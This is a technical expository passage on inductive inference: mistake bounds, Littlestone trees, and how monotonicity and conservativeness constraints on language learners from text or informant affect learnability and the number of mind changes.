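Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues proved in *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) that a learner can guarantee finitely many mistakes exactly when the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, meaning a single tree whose questions never end. If an infinite tree exists, an adversary can force a mistake in every round. The sets $\{x \leq z\}$ of natural numbers have no infinite tree, because after one answer "out" only finitely many candidates remain. The corresponding sets of real numbers do have one, because the adversary can always ask about a point between the largest number answered "in" and the smallest answered "out". Bousquet and colleagues also define an ordinal version of Littlestone dimension, which is $\omega$ for thresholds on the natural numbers and $\omega+1$ for thresholds on all the integers,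 where an answer "in" to the first question leaves essentially the natural-number problem.

In this model, the adversary does not have to choose a target in advance. After each round, some language must fit all the answers so far, but it can be a different language each time. For the class of all finite sets, the adversary can therefore keep presenting new numbers and contradicting the learner forever, because finitely many answers always fit some finite set. If the target is a fixed finite set $F$, however, a learner that answers "in" only for numbers it has already seen labelled "in" makes at most $|F|$ mistakes.

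*When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) studies the version with a fixed target and allows the limit on mistakes to depend on that target. Such limits exist exactly when the class is a union of countably many classes that each have finite Littlestone dimension. Lu's learner runs an optimal predictor for each of these smaller classes and follows the one whose position in the list plus number of past mistakes is lowest. Every countable class meets the condition, since each language can form a class of its own.

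Neither condition implies the other. The class of finite sets satisfies Lu's condition but has an infinite Littlestone tree. Conversely, Bousquet and colleagues give a class in which the target is an unknown real number $y$ and each question is whether $y$ belongs to some finite set of real numbers. The learner predicts "no" until its first mistake, after which only the members of one finite set remain, so it makes finitely many mistakes on every sequence. But that set may be of any size, and no limit on the number of mistakes can depend only on $y$. Anyone applying either result must decide whether the target is fixed in advance and whether the limit should depend on the target or on the data.

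### When the last change will come

A learner with a small mind-change bound can still take arbitrarily long to converge. For the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 2, the bound is one, but that change can come arbitrarily late. We can tell from the bound that learning is over only if the learner's counter is at zero, which means it has no mind changes left. This happens after the numbers 7, 3, 10 and 5 in the earlier example. If the target in that example had been $\{7\}$, the counter would have stayed at 7 forever.

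A bound on the number of mistakes also doesn't limit how late they can come. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, illustrate this with a learner that must output a new string of the target language at every step but doesn't have to identify the language. Suppose there are two candidate languages that share exactly a million strings, and the adversary presents the shared strings first. The learner can output shared strings as long as unseen ones remain. At step 1,000,001, it has to choose a string that belongs to only one of the languages, and it may choose wrongly. It makes at most one mistake, but that mistake can come later if the languages share more strings.

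This difficulty remains when the data are random. A guarantee of finitely many mistakes does not limit when the last one occurs, so Bousquet and colleagues had to add steps to their online learner to obtain learning rates.

Reducing the number of mistakes can delay convergence. For finite classes, Kleinberg and colleagues found a method that makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes on a class of $N$ languages and also achieves the best possible guarantee for the time of the last mistake. For an infinite list of languages, a learner can limit its mistakes on the $i$-th language to roughly $\log i$, but they proved that any learner that matches the best earlier guarantees on convergence time must make a number of mistakes proportional to $i$.

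## Requiring each new hypothesis to generalise the last

A mind-change count treats all revisions alike, whether the new hypothesis adds strings to the old one, removes some, or replaces it altogether. Researchers have also restricted the kinds of revision a learner may make. The best-known restrictions require the learner to generalise, so that its hypotheses grow toward the target, as they do for the learner that computes greatest common divisors.

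Zeugmann and Lange connect these restrictions with a long debate in machine learning. Some researchers wanted a learner to generalise as little as the examples require and extend its hypothesis step by step. Others wanted it to start with a very general hypothesis and narrow it down. If each hypothesis generalises the last, a user can rely on any string the learner has accepted, because every later hypothesis will also include it. A learner that starts with a small hypothesis and extends it cautiously may also avoid overgeneralisation, which Jain and Sharma (1998), in *Generalization and specialization strategies for learning r.e. languages*, say these strategies are meant to address.

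Jantke formalised the idea in 1991, inspired by work on non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can make a reasoner withdraw earlier conclusions. Wiehagen refined it the same year. Both studied the learning of computable functions. *Monotonic Versus Non-monotonic Language Learning* (Lange and Zeugmann, 1993) studied the constraints for languages.

### Three constraints and their duals

Let $t$ be a text for the target $L$, let $h_i$ be the learner's hypothesis after $i$ examples, and let $S_j$ be the set of strings among the first $j$ examples. Each constraint applies to a learner that identifies the class in the limit and must hold for all $i < j$ on every text for every language in the class.

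| Constraint | Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly monotone | $L(h_i) \subseteq L(h_j)$ | The learner never drops a string |
| Monotone | $L(h_i) \cap L \subseteq L(h_j) \cap L$ | The learner never drops a string of the target |
| Weakly monotone | If $S_j \subseteq L(h_i)$, then $L(h_i) \subseteq L(h_j)$ | The learner drops strings from a hypothesis only after the data have contradicted it |

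By definition, a strongly monotone learner also meets the other two constraints.

In 1992 Kapur introduced dual versions for learners that work by specialising. They apply the same requirements to the complements of the languages, meaning the strings left out:

- A *dual strongly monotone* learner only shrinks its hypothesis, so $L(h_j) \subseteq L(h_i)$.
- A *dual monotone* learner never adds a wrong string that an earlier hypothesis left out, so $L(h_j) \setminus L \subseteq L(h_i) \setminus L$.
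- A *dual weakly monotone* learner only shrinks a hypothesis that still fits the data. If $S_j \subseteq L(h_i)$, then $L(h_j) \subseteq L(h_i)$.

### One run under all three constraints

Suppose the target is the set of positive even numbers and the text begins 36, 72, 12, 6, 8. The table shows a possible run and which constraints permit the change at each step.

| Example | New hypothesis | Effect of the change | Strongly monotone | Monotone | Weakly monotone |
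|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | multiples of 9 | (first guess) | | | |
| 72 | multiples of 18 | Drops 9, 27, …, all wrong, although the old hypothesis fits the data | no | yes | no |
| 12 | multiples of 12 | Drops 18, which is in the target, after 12 has contradicted the old hypothesis | no | no | yes |
| 6 | multiples of 3 | Only adds numbers | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | multiples of 2 | Drops 3, 9, …, all wrong, after 8 has contradicted the old hypothesis | no | yes | yes |

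The monotone and weakly monotone constraints give different results for the second and third hypotheses. Monotonicity depends on whether the dropped strings belong to the target, which the learner doesn't know. Weak monotonicity depends only on whether the data have refuted the hypothesis, which a learner with decidable hypotheses can check.

Dual strong monotonicity permits only the change from the multiples of 9 to the multiples of 18, since every later change adds numbers. Dual monotonicity forbids only the change to the multiples of 3, which adds wrong numbers such as 3. Dual weak monotonicity permits the whole run.

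A single run cannot establish that a learner is monotone. The examples 36 and 72 could also begin a text for the multiples of 9, and changing to the multiples of 18 would then drop 9, which is in the target. A monotone learner for the class of all sets of multiples therefore cannot make this change, even though it drops no correct elements when the target is the even numbers.

Doskoč and Kötzing use a similar observation to show that a learner required to be monotone on every text, including texts for languages outside the class, must be strongly monotone. If it dropped a string $x$, the next example could be $x$, so $x$ would be in the target and dropping it would violate the constraint. Monotone learning is therefore more permissive than strongly monotone learning only because the constraint applies just to texts for the languages the learner is meant to learn.

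### A strongly monotone learner cannot retreat

To show that strongly monotone learning is weaker than monotone learning, Doskoč and Kötzing use a class that also appeared in the discussion of accumulation order. It consists of the set of even numbers $E = \{0, 2, 4, \ldots\}$ and, for every $k \geq 0$, the set

$$D_k = \{0, 2, \ldots, 2k\} \cup \{2k+1\}.$$

**A monotone learner succeeds.** It guesses $E$ until it sees an odd number $2k+1$, then switches to $D_k$ and never changes again. The switch drops $2k+2$, $2k+4$ and so on, but none of these belongs to the target $D_k$. If the target is $E$, the learner never switches.

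**No strongly monotone learner succeeds.** Given a text for $E$, the learner must guess $E$ after finitely many examples. For large enough $k$, none of these examples exceeds $2k$, so they all belong to $D_k$ and could also begin a text for $D_k$. If $D_k$ is the target, the learner must eventually drop $2k+2$, which its guess of $E$ included.

For example, a learner that guesses $E$ after seeing 0, 2 and 4 cannot later identify $\{0, 2, 4, 5\}$, because its hypothesis already contains 6. Waiting for more even numbers before guessing $E$ does not help, since a larger $k$ always remains possible. The failure is caused by the order in which the data can arrive. The proof does not assume that the learner is computable or that it settles on one description of its hypothesis, so neither more computing power nor behaviourally correct learning helps.

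### A monotone learner may have to drop strings it will need again

A further class separates monotone from weakly monotone learning. Each of its languages contains exactly one number from each of the pairs 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. It consists of:

- the set $E$ of even numbers;
- for every $k \geq 1$, the set $B_k$ with the even numbers below $2k$ and the odd numbers above $2k$;
- for all $m > k \geq 1$, the set $C_{k,m}$ with the even numbers below $2k$, the odd numbers between $2k$ and $2m$, and the even numbers from $2m$ on.

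For example, $B_2 = \{0, 2, 5, 7, 9, 11, \ldots\}$ and $C_{2,4} = \{0, 2, 5, 7, 8, 10, \ldots\}$.

Suppose a monotone learner identified this class. We present a text for $E$ until the learner guesses $E$, and choose $k$ so that all examples so far lie below $2k$. We then continue with a text for $B_k$ until the learner guesses $B_k$, and choose $m > k$ so that all examples so far lie below $2m$. These examples also belong to $C_{k,m}$, so $C_{k,m}$ may be the target. In that case the learner is not monotone, because $2m$ belongs to the target and the learner dropped it between guessing $E$ and guessing $B_k$.

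Identification by enumeration succeeds on this class without violating weak monotonicity. A wrong guess contains the wrong number from some pair, and the right number from that pair must appear in the text and refute the guess. The learner can therefore keep each hypothesis until the data contradict it. As with the previous class, unlimited computing power would not help a monotone learner.

Angluin's pattern languages also separate the two constraints, but for a different reason. Suppose a strongly monotone learner identified them, using patterns as hypotheses. To find out whether $L(p) \subseteq L(q)$, an algorithm could present strings of $L(p)$ until the learner outputs a pattern that describes $L(p)$. The algorithm can recognise such a pattern because it is decidable whether two patterns describe the same language, as Angluin showed.

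If all the strings used so far also belong to $L(q)$, they could begin a text for $L(q)$. On that text, the learner would have to generalise its hypothesis from $L(p)$ to $L(q)$, so $L(p) \subseteq L(q)$. If any of the strings lies outside $L(q)$, then $L(p)$ is not a subset of $L(q)$. The learner could therefore be used to decide inclusion between pattern languages, which no algorithm can do.

In *Characterizations of Class Preserving Monotonic and Dual Monotonic Language Learning*, Zeugmann, Lange and Kapur (1992) suggested using this connection to attack the inclusion problem, which was then open. After other researchers proved that inclusion is undecidable, Zeugmann and Lange could report that the pattern languages are not even monotonically learnable with hypotheses from the class. The obstacle is purely computational, because Jantke had shown that a strongly monotone learner could identify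 the pattern languages from text if an algorithm could decide inclusion.

### Why weakly monotone and conservative learners have the same power

A *conservative* learner, which keeps its hypothesis until the data contradict it, is also weakly monotone. If the data up to step $j$ still fit $h_i$, the learner has kept $h_i$, so $h_j = h_i$.

A weakly monotone learner has slightly more freedom, because it may enlarge a hypothesis that still fits. In the earlier example with multiples, it could change from the multiples of 12 to the multiples of 6 after seeing only 12. The extra freedom does not make more classes learnable, because a weakly monotone learner can never overgeneralise either. Suppose the target is $L$ and the learner guesses a proper superset of $L$. No string of $L$ contradicts this guess, so every later hypothesis must contain it, and the learner never reaches $L$.

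A weakly monotone learner $M$ with decidable hypotheses can therefore be turned into a conservative learner $M'$. The new learner simulates $M$ but keeps its own hypothesis as long as the data fit, and adopts $M$'s current hypothesis only when they do not. After $M$ has settled on a correct hypothesis, there are two cases:

- If the data contradict the hypothesis of $M'$, it adopts the correct one from $M$ and keeps it.
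- If the data never contradict the hypothesis of $M'$, that hypothesis contains the whole target. It came from $M$, so it is not a proper superset of the target, and it must therefore be correct.

The conversion requires checking whether the data fit a hypothesis. No general check exists for languages that a program can only list (recursively enumerable, or r.e., languages). Jain and Sharma nevertheless proved, in *On Monotonic Strategies for Learning R.e. Languages*, that the two kinds of learner have the same power for these languages too.

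Zeugmann and Lange relate this behaviour to Karl Popper's view that a hypothesis is legitimate if data can refute it whenever it is wrong. Every wrong hypothesis of a conservative learner lacks some string of the target, so a text will eventually refute it. A learner that overgeneralises and later corrects itself does not meet this standard.

### Two meanings of "the smallest language that fits"

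Zeugmann and Lange treat the monotonicity constraints as ways to define "smallest" precisely in the subset principle. Suppose the learner has seen the set $S$ and now guesses $L(h)$. Every language in the class that contains $S$ may still be the target.

A strongly monotone learner must be able to grow from $L(h)$ to any of these languages, so $L(h)$ has to be a subset of all of them. A weakly monotone learner only has to ensure that none of them is a proper subset of $L(h)$. In the class of $E$ and the sets $D_k$, after the examples 0, 2 and 4, none of the candidates $E$, $D_2$, $D_3$ and so on contains another, so they all meet the weaker condition and none meets the stronger one. On a text for $E$, a strongly monotone learner would have to wait forever, while a conservative learner can guess $E$ at once.

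As Gold's example showed, guessing a smallest language does not ensure convergence. The learner also needs a finite amount of evidence that justifies its final hypothesis. Zeugmann and colleagues describe that evidence as a finite set $T_j \subseteq L_j$ for each language and show how the condition on it changes with the constraint:

| Kind of learning from text | If $T_j \subseteq L_k$, then … | Procedure for $T_j$ |
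|---|---|---|
| Finite | $L_k = L_j$ | Prints $T_j$ and stops |
| Strongly monotone | $L_j \subseteq L_k$ | Prints $T_j$ and stops |
| Weakly monotone or conservative | $L_k$ is not a proper subset of $L_j$ | Prints $T_j$ and stops |
| In the limit, without a constraint | $L_k$ is not a proper subset of $L_j$ | Prints $T_j$ but need not signal the end |

The sets for strongly monotone learning are the characteristic sets defined earlier, and those in the last two rows are tell-tales. For strongly and weakly monotone learning, the procedure may require a different listing of the same languages. The last row is Angluin's theorem. The third row characterises the families that a learner can identify without overgeneralising, a problem she had left open.

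A tell-tale for $L(h)$ can be obtained by running a conservative learner on a fixed text for $L(h)$ until it outputs $h$, then taking the set of strings read so far. If a smaller language in the class contained all these strings, the learner could never abandon $L(h)$ when that smaller language was the target. If the learner never outputs $h$ on this text, the procedure yields no tell-tale, but $h$ can be left out because the learner settles on at least one description of every language in the class.

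Conversely, a learner that can compute whole tell-tales guesses $L_j$ only after all of $T_j$ has appeared, and keeps that guess until the data contradict it. For the pattern languages, the shortest strings of each language form a tell-tale. The pattern $0x_01$, for instance, has the tell-tale $\{001, 011\}$ over the alphabet $\{0, 1\}$. A conservative learner can therefore identify this class, although a monotone one cannot.

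Monotone learning does not fit into the table because a separate finite set for each language doesn't record enough information. Whether a monotone learner may replace one hypothesis with another depends on which strings each hypothesis shares with the target language. Zeugmann and colleagues therefore had to add a computable relation that specifies which hypotheses may follow which.

### Some identifiable families require overgeneralisation

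The only difference between the last two rows of the table is whether the procedure signals that it has finished. This is enough to separate conservative learning from identification in the limit. Zeugmann and Lange prove it with a family that contains, for every $k$, the infinite language

$$I_k = \{a^k b,\ a^k b^2,\ a^k b^3, \ldots\}.$$

If the $k$-th program halts on input $k$ after $x$ steps, the family also contains the finite languages

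$$F_{k,d} = \{a^k b, \ldots, a^k b^d\} \quad\text{for } d = 1, \ldots, x.$$

This is an indexed family even though no algorithm can decide in general whether the program halts. Each $k$ has infinitely many positions in the list, and the $j$-th of these describes $I_k$ unless the program has halted within $j$ steps.

A learner can identify the family if it is allowed to overgeneralise. When it sees $a^k b$, it guesses $I_k$ and runs the $k$-th program for more and more steps. If the program halts after $x$ steps and no string with more than $x$ letters $b$ has appeared in the text, the learner changes to the smallest $F_{k,d}$ that fits. It returns to $I_k$ if such a string appears later. The change from $I_k$ to $F_{k,d}$ drops strings that no example has contradicted.

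A conservative learner cannot make that change. Suppose one could identify the family and was given $a^k b, a^k b^2, a^k b^3, \ldots$. This is a text for $I_k$, so after some number $z$ of examples the hypothesis must contain all of them and also $a^k b^{z+1}$. If the program halted after $z$ or more steps, $F_{k,z}$ would be in the family, and the same examples could begin a text for it. The learner could not then abandon its hypothesis, which would be too large. So the program halts in fewer than $z$ steps or never, and running it for $z$ steps would show which, solving the halting problem.

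The argument therefore rules out only computable learners. A learner with unlimited computing power could find out whether the program halts and wait for a string with more than $x$ letters $b$ before guessing $I_k$. More generally, it could wait for the complete tell-tale of any language and then behave conservatively.

### The order of the constraints

For indexed families learned from text, with hypotheses that describe only languages of the class, the kinds of learning form a chain in which each makes more classes learnable than the one before:

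$$\text{finite} \subset \text{strongly monotone} \subset \text{monotone} \subset \text{weakly monotone} \subset \text{in the limit}.$$

| Comparison | Class learnable only with the greater freedom | Cause of the difference for this class | With labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite and strongly monotone | All sets of one or two numbers | Data | The difference remains |
| Strongly monotone and monotone | $E$ and all $D_k$ | Data | The difference remains |
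| Monotone and weakly monotone | $E$, all $B_k$ and all $C_{k,m}$ | Data | The difference remains |
| Weakly monotone and in the limit | All $I_k$ and the $F_{k,d}$ that exist | Computation | The difference disappears |

Most inclusions in the chain follow from the definitions, but the one from monotone to weakly monotone needs an argument, because a monotone learner may shrink a hypothesis that still fits the data. Suppose the learner guesses a language $L$ from the class when the target is a proper subset $L'$, and later changes its guess to $L'$, as it must. All the data it has seen by then also belong to $L$, so they could begin a text for $L$. On that text the target is $L$, so the change to $L'$ drops strings of the target, which monotonicity forbids.

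A monotone learner whose hypotheses all come from the class can therefore never overgeneralise, so tell-tales can be computed from it, as from a conservative learner. These tell-tales can then be used to build a conservative learner for the same family.

The argument fails if the learner may guess a language outside the class. It can then guess a language that is too large and withdraw the guess later, since a language outside the class cannot be the target. For languages that a program can list, Kötzing and Palenta construct a class that a monotone learner can identify but no weakly monotone learner can, so the constraints no longer form a chain in that setting.

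With an informant, weak monotonicity does not reduce the range of indexed families that can be learned, because identification by enumeration then works for every indexed family and changes a hypothesis only when the data contradict it. The other constraints still exclude some families. A learner may guess $E$ after seeing finitely many numbers with their labels, and a set $D_k$ with a large enough $k$ will agree with all of those labels. If the target is $D_k$, a strongly monotone learner cannot change its guess from $E$ to $D_k$, just as with a text.

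Zeugmann and Lange also found that if a strongly monotone learner can identify an indexed family from an informant, with hypotheses from the class, then a conservative learner can identify the same family from text. Suppose the strongly monotone learner guesses $L$ after seeing the strings in $P$ labelled "in" and those in $N$ labelled "out". If a proper subset $L'$ of $L$ in the class contained $P$, it would also exclude $N$, because everything outside $L$ is outside $L'$. The same labels could then come from an informant for $L'$, and the learner would have to shrink its guess, which strong monotonicity forbids. So $P$ is a tell-tale for $L$, and positive examples are enough for the conservative learner.

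### Learning only by specialising

A learner from text that may only shrink its hypotheses, and must choose them from the class, can learn no more than a finite learner. Suppose its first guess is $L$. The target must lie inside $L$, since later guesses can only shrink. If the target were a proper subset $L'$, the learner would eventually guess $L'$, but the data up to then would also fit $L$. If $L$ were the target, the learner would then have to grow its hypothesis again, which is not allowed. So its first guess must be correct. The shrinking learner described earlier could start with an incorrect guess only because that guess, the union $U_k$, lay outside the class.

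From text, strongly monotone learning is thus more powerful than its dual, because a text presents only strings that belong to the target. With an informant, a learner can exchange the labels "in" and "out" and work with the complement of every language, so that growing hypotheses become shrinking ones. For example, a strongly monotone learner can identify all sets of one or two numbers, so a dual strongly monotone learner can identify all sets that lack one or two numbers. *Monotonic and Dual Monotonic Language Learning* (Lange, Zeugmann and Kapur, 1996) works out the relations between all these constraints for both kinds of data. Monotone and dual monotone learning are incomparable, since each can identify some families that the other cannot.

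Dual weak monotonicity is the most permissive of these constraints for learning from text. It allows a learner to withdraw a hypothesis that is too large before any example contradicts it, as the learner for the languages $I_k$ and $F_{k,d}$ must do. Jain and Sharma proved that the constraint does not restrict learning of languages that a program can list. Zeugmann and colleagues left open in 1992 whether it restricts learning of indexed families with hypotheses from the class.

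### When conservative learning is a restriction

Published statements about conservative learning appear to conflict. Zeugmann and Lange write that it is a restriction for indexed families but not for arbitrary r.e. languages, and cite a 1986 textbook by Osherson, Stob and Weinstein. Kötzing and Palenta prove that it is a restriction for r.e. languages as well. The answer depends on the learner and the data:

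| Setting | Does conservative learning make fewer classes learnable? |
|---|---|
| Indexed families from text, computable learner | Yes |
| R.e. languages from text, computable learner | Yes |
| Languages from text, learner with unlimited computing power | No |
| R.e. languages from text, computable learner that sees only the set of examples so far | No |
| Indexed families from an informant, computable learner | No |
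| Computable functions from their values, computable learner | Yes |

The family of the languages $I_k$ and $F_{k,d}$ confirms the second row. Its languages are also r.e., and the learner still fails if it is allowed to output listing programs. The proof only needs a point at which a hypothesis has listed all the examples so far and one longer string, and this must eventually happen on a text for $I_k$. Zeugmann and Lange's remark therefore cannot apply to computable learners that see the full text, but it is true of learners with unlimited computing power, which can wait for complete tell-tales.

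In the fourth row, the learner cannot use the order of the examples or count repetitions. This restriction makes fewer classes learnable, but according to Kötzing and Palenta, also requiring the learner to be conservative excludes no further classes.

The last row concerns computable functions. Zeugmann and colleagues report, citing Freivalds, Kinber and Wiehagen, that requiring a learner to be conservative restricts the learning of these functions even when the data are complete. A function's values determine it as fully as an informant determines a language. Learning by enumeration may not be possible here, however, because an arbitrary class of computable functions need not have a list whose members one procedure can check against the data.

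## Measuring what monotonicity costs in mind changes

A monotonicity constraint can leave a class learnable but force the learner to revise its hypothesis more often. Efim Kinber asked in 1992 whether this happens, and Zeugmann and Lange answered him for indexed families learned from text. They take a family that a constrained learner can identify within a fixed number of mind changes, relax the constraint, and ask whether fewer mind changes are then enough on every text.

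### One mind change is always monotone

Suppose a learner identifies a class with at most one mind change, and on a text for $L$ it switches from $h$ to $h'$. It cannot switch again, so $h'$ must be correct. Then

$$L(h) \cap L \;\subseteq\; L \;=\; L(h') \cap L,$$

which is the condition for monotonicity. The first guess may have been anything, since a correct hypothesis contains every string of the target. Any class learnable with one mind change is therefore learnable monotonically with one. The switch cannot add a wrong string either, so the learner is also dual monotone.

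Strong monotonicity is different because it also forbids dropping wrong strings. For the class consisting of the even numbers $E$ and the sets $D_k$, the learner that Kötzing and Palenta describe makes at most one mind change, but no strongly monotone learner can identify the class.

The argument also fails for two mind changes, because the middle hypothesis may be wrong. The learner may drop a correct string when it adopts that hypothesis and restore the string at the second change.

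### Strong monotonicity can double the number of changes

In the families below, "program $k$ halts after $x$ steps" means that the $k$-th computer program does so on input $k$. For every $k$, the first family contains the infinite language $I_k = \{a^k b, a^k b^2, a^k b^3, \ldots\}$. If program $k$ halts after $x$ steps, it also contains

$$F_k = \{a^k b, \ldots, a^k b^x\} \cup \{a^k c^x\} \quad\text{and}\quad G_k = I_k \cup \{a^k d^x\}.$$

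A monotone learner needs one mind change. It guesses $I_k$ until a string with a $c$ or a $d$ appears, and that string determines whether it switches to $F_k$ or $G_k$.

A strongly monotone learner cannot begin with $I_k$, because it could never shrink that guess to $F_k$. It can begin with a more cautious hypothesis,

$$H_k = \{a^k b^z : \text{program } k \text{ has not halted in fewer than } z \text{ steps}\}.$$

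Membership in $H_k$ is decidable, so the learner can output this hypothesis without knowing whether the program halts. If the program halts after $x$ steps, $H_k$ contains only the strings up to $a^k b^x$, and otherwise it equals $I_k$. On a text for $G_k$, the learner may have to change its mind twice, from $H_k$ to $I_k$ when $a^k b^{x+1}$ appears, and then to $G_k$ when $a^k d^x$ appears.

No strongly monotone learner can succeed with only one mind change. A learner shown the strings of $I_k$ in order makes its first guess after some number $z$ of examples. If the program halts after $x > z$ steps, those examples could also begin a text for $F_k$, so the guess cannot contain $a^k b^{x+1}$. The learner must then change its guess to reach $I_k$, and change it again if $a^k d^x$ appears. If one change were always enough, this case could never occur, so the program would either halt within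 $z$ steps or never halt. Running it for $z$ steps would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Zeugmann and Lange make the gap arbitrarily large by building further halting computations into the family. For every $n \geq 1$, some family requires $n+1$ mind changes under strong monotonicity but only one under monotonicity.

### When dropping strong monotonicity saves nothing

The gap arises only if the strongly monotone learner may guess languages outside the family, such as $H_k$ when the program halts. If every hypothesis must describe a language in the family, strong monotonicity can make learning impossible, but when learning is still possible, it never requires more mind changes.

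To see why, suppose a family requires $n+1$ mind changes from a strongly monotone learner. Lange and Zeugmann (1995), in *Trading Monotonicity Demands versus Efficiency*, note that the learner can be made to fit all the data and to change only when contradicted, without any extra mind changes. Each change then strictly enlarges its hypothesis, so a text with $n+1$ changes yields a chain of $n+2$ languages in the family, each a proper subset of the next. As shown earlier, such a chain forces $n+1$ changes on every learner, constrained or not. For example, the learner that identifies sets of one to $n$ numbers by listing what it has seen is strongly monotone and already makes as few mind changes as possible.

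Dropping strong monotonicity doesn't always save mind changes, even with hypotheses from outside the family. If we remove every $G_k$ from the first family, the strongly monotone learner still starts with $H_k$ but needs only one change, to $I_k$ or to $F_k$. An unconstrained learner also needs one. A learner that never changed its mind could guess $I_k$ only after ruling out $F_k$, so it would again solve the halting problem.

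The same holds for larger numbers of changes. For each language $L$ in this reduced family, we add the language $L \cup \{d\}$. If a learner could identify the enlarged family with one change, we could present a text for $L$ until the learner guessed $L$, and then present $d$, which would force a change. The learner must therefore have made no change before $d$ appeared, so it would identify the reduced family without any, which is impossible. The enlarged family requires two changes with or without the constraint. Repeating this step gives a family that requires $n+1$ changes either way, for every $n \geq 0$.

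### Three changes under monotonicity, two under weak monotonicity

Relaxing monotonicity to weak monotonicity can also save mind changes, and here the hypotheses need not come from outside the family. Zeugmann and Lange prove this with four languages for each $k$. If program $k$ halts after $x$ steps, they are:

| Language | Strings |
|---|---|
| $I_k$ | $a^k b,\ a^k b^2,\ a^k b^3, \ldots$ |
| $J_k$ | all of $I_k$, and $b^k a$ |
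| $X_k$ | $a^k b, \ldots, a^k b^x$, and $b^k a$ and $a^k c^x$ |
| $Y_k$ | all of $X_k$, and $a^k d^x$ |

If the program never halts, $X_k$ and $Y_k$ both equal $J_k$ by definition. Membership is decidable in every case, so a learner can guess $X_k$ without knowing which case holds.

Both learners guess $I_k$ until $b^k a$ appears. The monotone learner then guesses $J_k$, and switches to $X_k$ only if $a^k c^x$ appears or to $Y_k$ only if $a^k d^x$ appears. The weakly monotone learner guesses $X_k$ as soon as $b^k a$ appears. It later switches to $Y_k$ if $a^k d^x$ appears, or to $J_k$ if a string with more than $x$ letters $b$ appears. The table shows both learners on two texts when the program halts after 100 steps.

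| Text begins | Target | Monotone learner | Weakly monotone learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^k b,\ b^k a,\ a^k c^{100},\ a^k d^{100}$ | $Y_k$ | $I_k, J_k, X_k, Y_k$ (3 changes) | $I_k, X_k, X_k, Y_k$ (2 changes) |
| $a^k b,\ b^k a,\ a^k b^{101}$ | $J_k$ | $I_k, J_k, J_k$ (1 change) | $I_k, X_k, J_k$ (2 changes) |

On the second text, the weakly monotone learner violates monotonicity when it moves from $I_k$ to $X_k$. It drops $a^k b^{101}$, which belongs to the target, and restores it one step later. Weak monotonicity permits this because $b^k a$ had already contradicted $I_k$.

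**No monotone learner can manage with two changes.** Suppose $M$ did so, using hypotheses that describe only languages of the family. The following procedure would decide whether program $k$ halts:

1. Present $a^k b, a^k b^2, \ldots$ until $M$ guesses $I_k$. The procedure can recognise this guess, because $I_k$ is the only language in the family that contains $a^k b$ but not $b^k a$.
2. Present $b^k a$, and then $a^k b, a^k b^2, \ldots$ again, until $M$'s hypothesis contains $b^k a$.
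3. Let $n$ be the number of examples so far, and run program $k$ for $n$ steps. If it halts, answer "halts". Otherwise answer "never halts".

Steps 1 and 2 both end, because $M$ must identify $I_k$ and $J_k$. The answer "halts" is clearly right. Suppose the procedure answered "never halts" but the program halted after $x > n$ steps. The examples so far would then fit $J_k$, $X_k$ and $Y_k$. Since the target might be $J_k$, monotonicity requires $M$ to keep all of $I_k$, so its hypothesis after step 2 must be $J_k$, which is one mind change. If the examples continue with a text for $X_k$ until $M$ guesses $X_k$, and then with a text for $Y_k$ until it guesses $Y_k$, $M$ makes two more mind changes. The total of three contradicts the assumption. The answer is therefore always right, but no procedure can solve the halting problem, so $M$ does not exist.

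Step 1 would not work if $M$ could guess languages outside the family, because the procedure could no longer recognise $I_k$. In their 1995 paper, Lange and Zeugmann avoid the problem by replacing all the languages $I_k$ with the single language $\{a, a^2, a^3, \ldots\}$. $M$ then needs the same number of examples before it guesses this language for every $k$, so the procedure can use that number as a constant. With this change, the lower bound of three holds for every hypothesis space.

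### How large the gaps can be

The gap between monotone and weakly monotone learning can also be arbitrarily large, as can most of the other gaps. The table shows what can happen for indexed families when a constraint is relaxed to the next weaker one. Where $n$ appears, for each $n$ in the range there is some family with that gap.

| Constraint | Relaxed to | Changes before | Changes after | Range |
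|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly monotone | Monotone | $n+1$ | 1 | $n \geq 1$ |
| Monotone | Weakly monotone | $n+1$ | 2 | $n \geq 2$ |
| Weakly monotone | No constraint | $n+1$ | 2 | $n \geq 2$ |
| Dual strongly monotone | Dual monotone | $n+1$ | 1 | $n \geq 1$ |
| Dual monotone | Dual weakly monotone | $n+1$ | 2 | $n \geq 2$ |
| Dual weakly monotone | No constraint | at most twice as many | | |

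For the third row, Lange and Zeugmann adapt a construction by Kinber. They build a small group of finite languages against each learner in a list of all learners. The construction adds a string to a language and presents it until the learner changes its hypothesis, then adds another. If the learner guesses the new string before seeing it, the construction stops and adds the language without that string to the group. The learner has then overgeneralised. A weakly monotone learner cannot correct this, so it must advance one string at a time.

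After $n$ changes, the construction stops, leaving only two relevant languages, one with one more string than the other. An unconstrained learner first guesses the larger language, which it refers to by position in the list without knowing how many strings the language has. If a search finds the smaller language, the learner switches to that one, then switches back if the extra string appears. Lange and Zeugmann left open whether the gap remains when the weakly monotone learner may guess only languages in the family.

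Dual weak monotonicity requires far fewer extra mind changes, because a learner can satisfy it by inserting an extra guess before each mind change. The extra guess is the language that contains only the first example. The constraint always allows this move because it shrinks the old hypothesis. Once two different strings have appeared, they contradict the extra guess, so the learner may then adopt any hypothesis. The extra guesses at most double the number of mind changes. Whether doubling is ever necessary remained open for indexed families.

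In *Language Learning from Texts*, Kinber and Stephan (1995) found a simpler pattern for arbitrary classes of languages that a program can list. Dual weak monotonicity requires no extra mind changes, and a weakly monotone learner can be made conservative without adding any. But when one constraint does not imply another, some class can be learned with only two mind changes under the first, while every learner of that class that satisfies the second makes an unbounded number.

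### When the price is learnability itself

In some cases an unconstrained learner needs only a few mind changes, but a weakly monotone learner fails however many it is allowed. The hypothesis space can cause this difference. For example, suppose a family contains $I_k$ for every $k$ and, if program $k$ halts after $x$ steps, also the finite language $\{a^k b, \ldots, a^k b^x\}$. For each $k$, the hypothesis space lists languages so that position $j$ describes the finite language if program $k$ has halted within $j$ steps, and $I_k$ otherwise.

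If the learner may use $H_k$ as a hypothesis, it needs at most one mind change. It first guesses $H_k$, which here always describes a language in the family, and switches to $I_k$ if the data contradict that guess. This learner is even strongly monotone.

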